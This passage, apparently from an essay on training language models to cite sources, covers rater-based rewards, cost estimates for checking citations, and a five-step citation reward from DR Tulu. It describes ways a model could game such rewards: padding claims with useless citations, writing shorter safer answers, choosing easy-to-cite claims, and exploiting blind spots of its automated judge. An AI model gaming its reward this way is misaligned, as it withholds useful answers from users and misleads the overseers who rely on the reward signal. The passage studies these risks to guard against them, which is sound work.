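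The rating form collected additional judgments, but training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equal. For GopherCite, a system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), raters judged separately whether an answer was plausible and whether the quoted evidence supported it. The software also forced every quotation to match the retrieved document word for word. This prevents invented quotations, but an exact quotation can still be irrelevant, out of context or false.

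### Rewarding support instead of appearance

Raters can score usefulness with the citations hidden, as they did in Liu and colleagues' study, and score support separately. A developer then has to combine the two scores. If the reward is a weighted sum, fluency can make up for bad citations. Requiring adequate support before an answer can win prevents this, but it may favour answers that copy their sources and miss the question, as some of Bing Chat's answers did.

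Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clear criteria for judging citations, along with tools that show them the relevant passages. The main obstacle to requiring source checks is cost. In Liu and colleagues' study, checking an answer took four minutes and cost one dollar. At that rate, checking both answers behind all 12,652 Search Arena votes would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $25,000. A developer who can't afford this could check a random sample of votes and measure how often the preferred answer has the worse citations.

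When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted their model rankings for answer length, number of citations and types of source, the scores moved closer together. Developers could adjust a reward in the same way so that extra links alone don't raise it. However, this would also somewhat reduce the reward for answers that have more citations because they cover more.

**Rewards for verified claims.** Software can check citations during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes such a reward for a research agent:

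1. Extract the claims from an answer and the citations attached to each one.
2. Calculate the share of citations that match a passage in the agent's store of sources.
3. Join the passages cited for each claim, and have a language model rate their support for it as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Have the model judge whether the joined passages are relevant to the claim.
5. Combine the scores for support and relevance into an F1 score, then add the share from step 2 with a fixed weight.

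An invented citation lowers this reward because it matches nothing in the store, but adding useless citations may not. If a claim has one supporting citation and four useless ones from the store, the joined text still contains the support, so the claim could receive full marks. Liu and colleagues' precision measure judges each citation separately and would give that claim one out of five. The reward also measures support rather than truth, so a claim that accurately repeats a cited page's false information scores well.

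There is still little evidence that such training reduces factual errors. None of the studies described here compared the errors of a model trained on ordinary preferences with those of a copy trained on checked citations. WebGPT gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but it also had access to the web, so the improvement cannot be credited to the ratings alone.

The likely side effects are easier to identify. A model can raise its share of supported claims by writing shorter, safer answers, as the lower number of correct claims in GPT-5's answers illustrates. It can also choose claims that are easy to cite over claims the user needs, or learn what its automated judge often misses. Developers who try these rewards should therefore have people check a sample of answers for errors and omissions, using sources the model did not choose.
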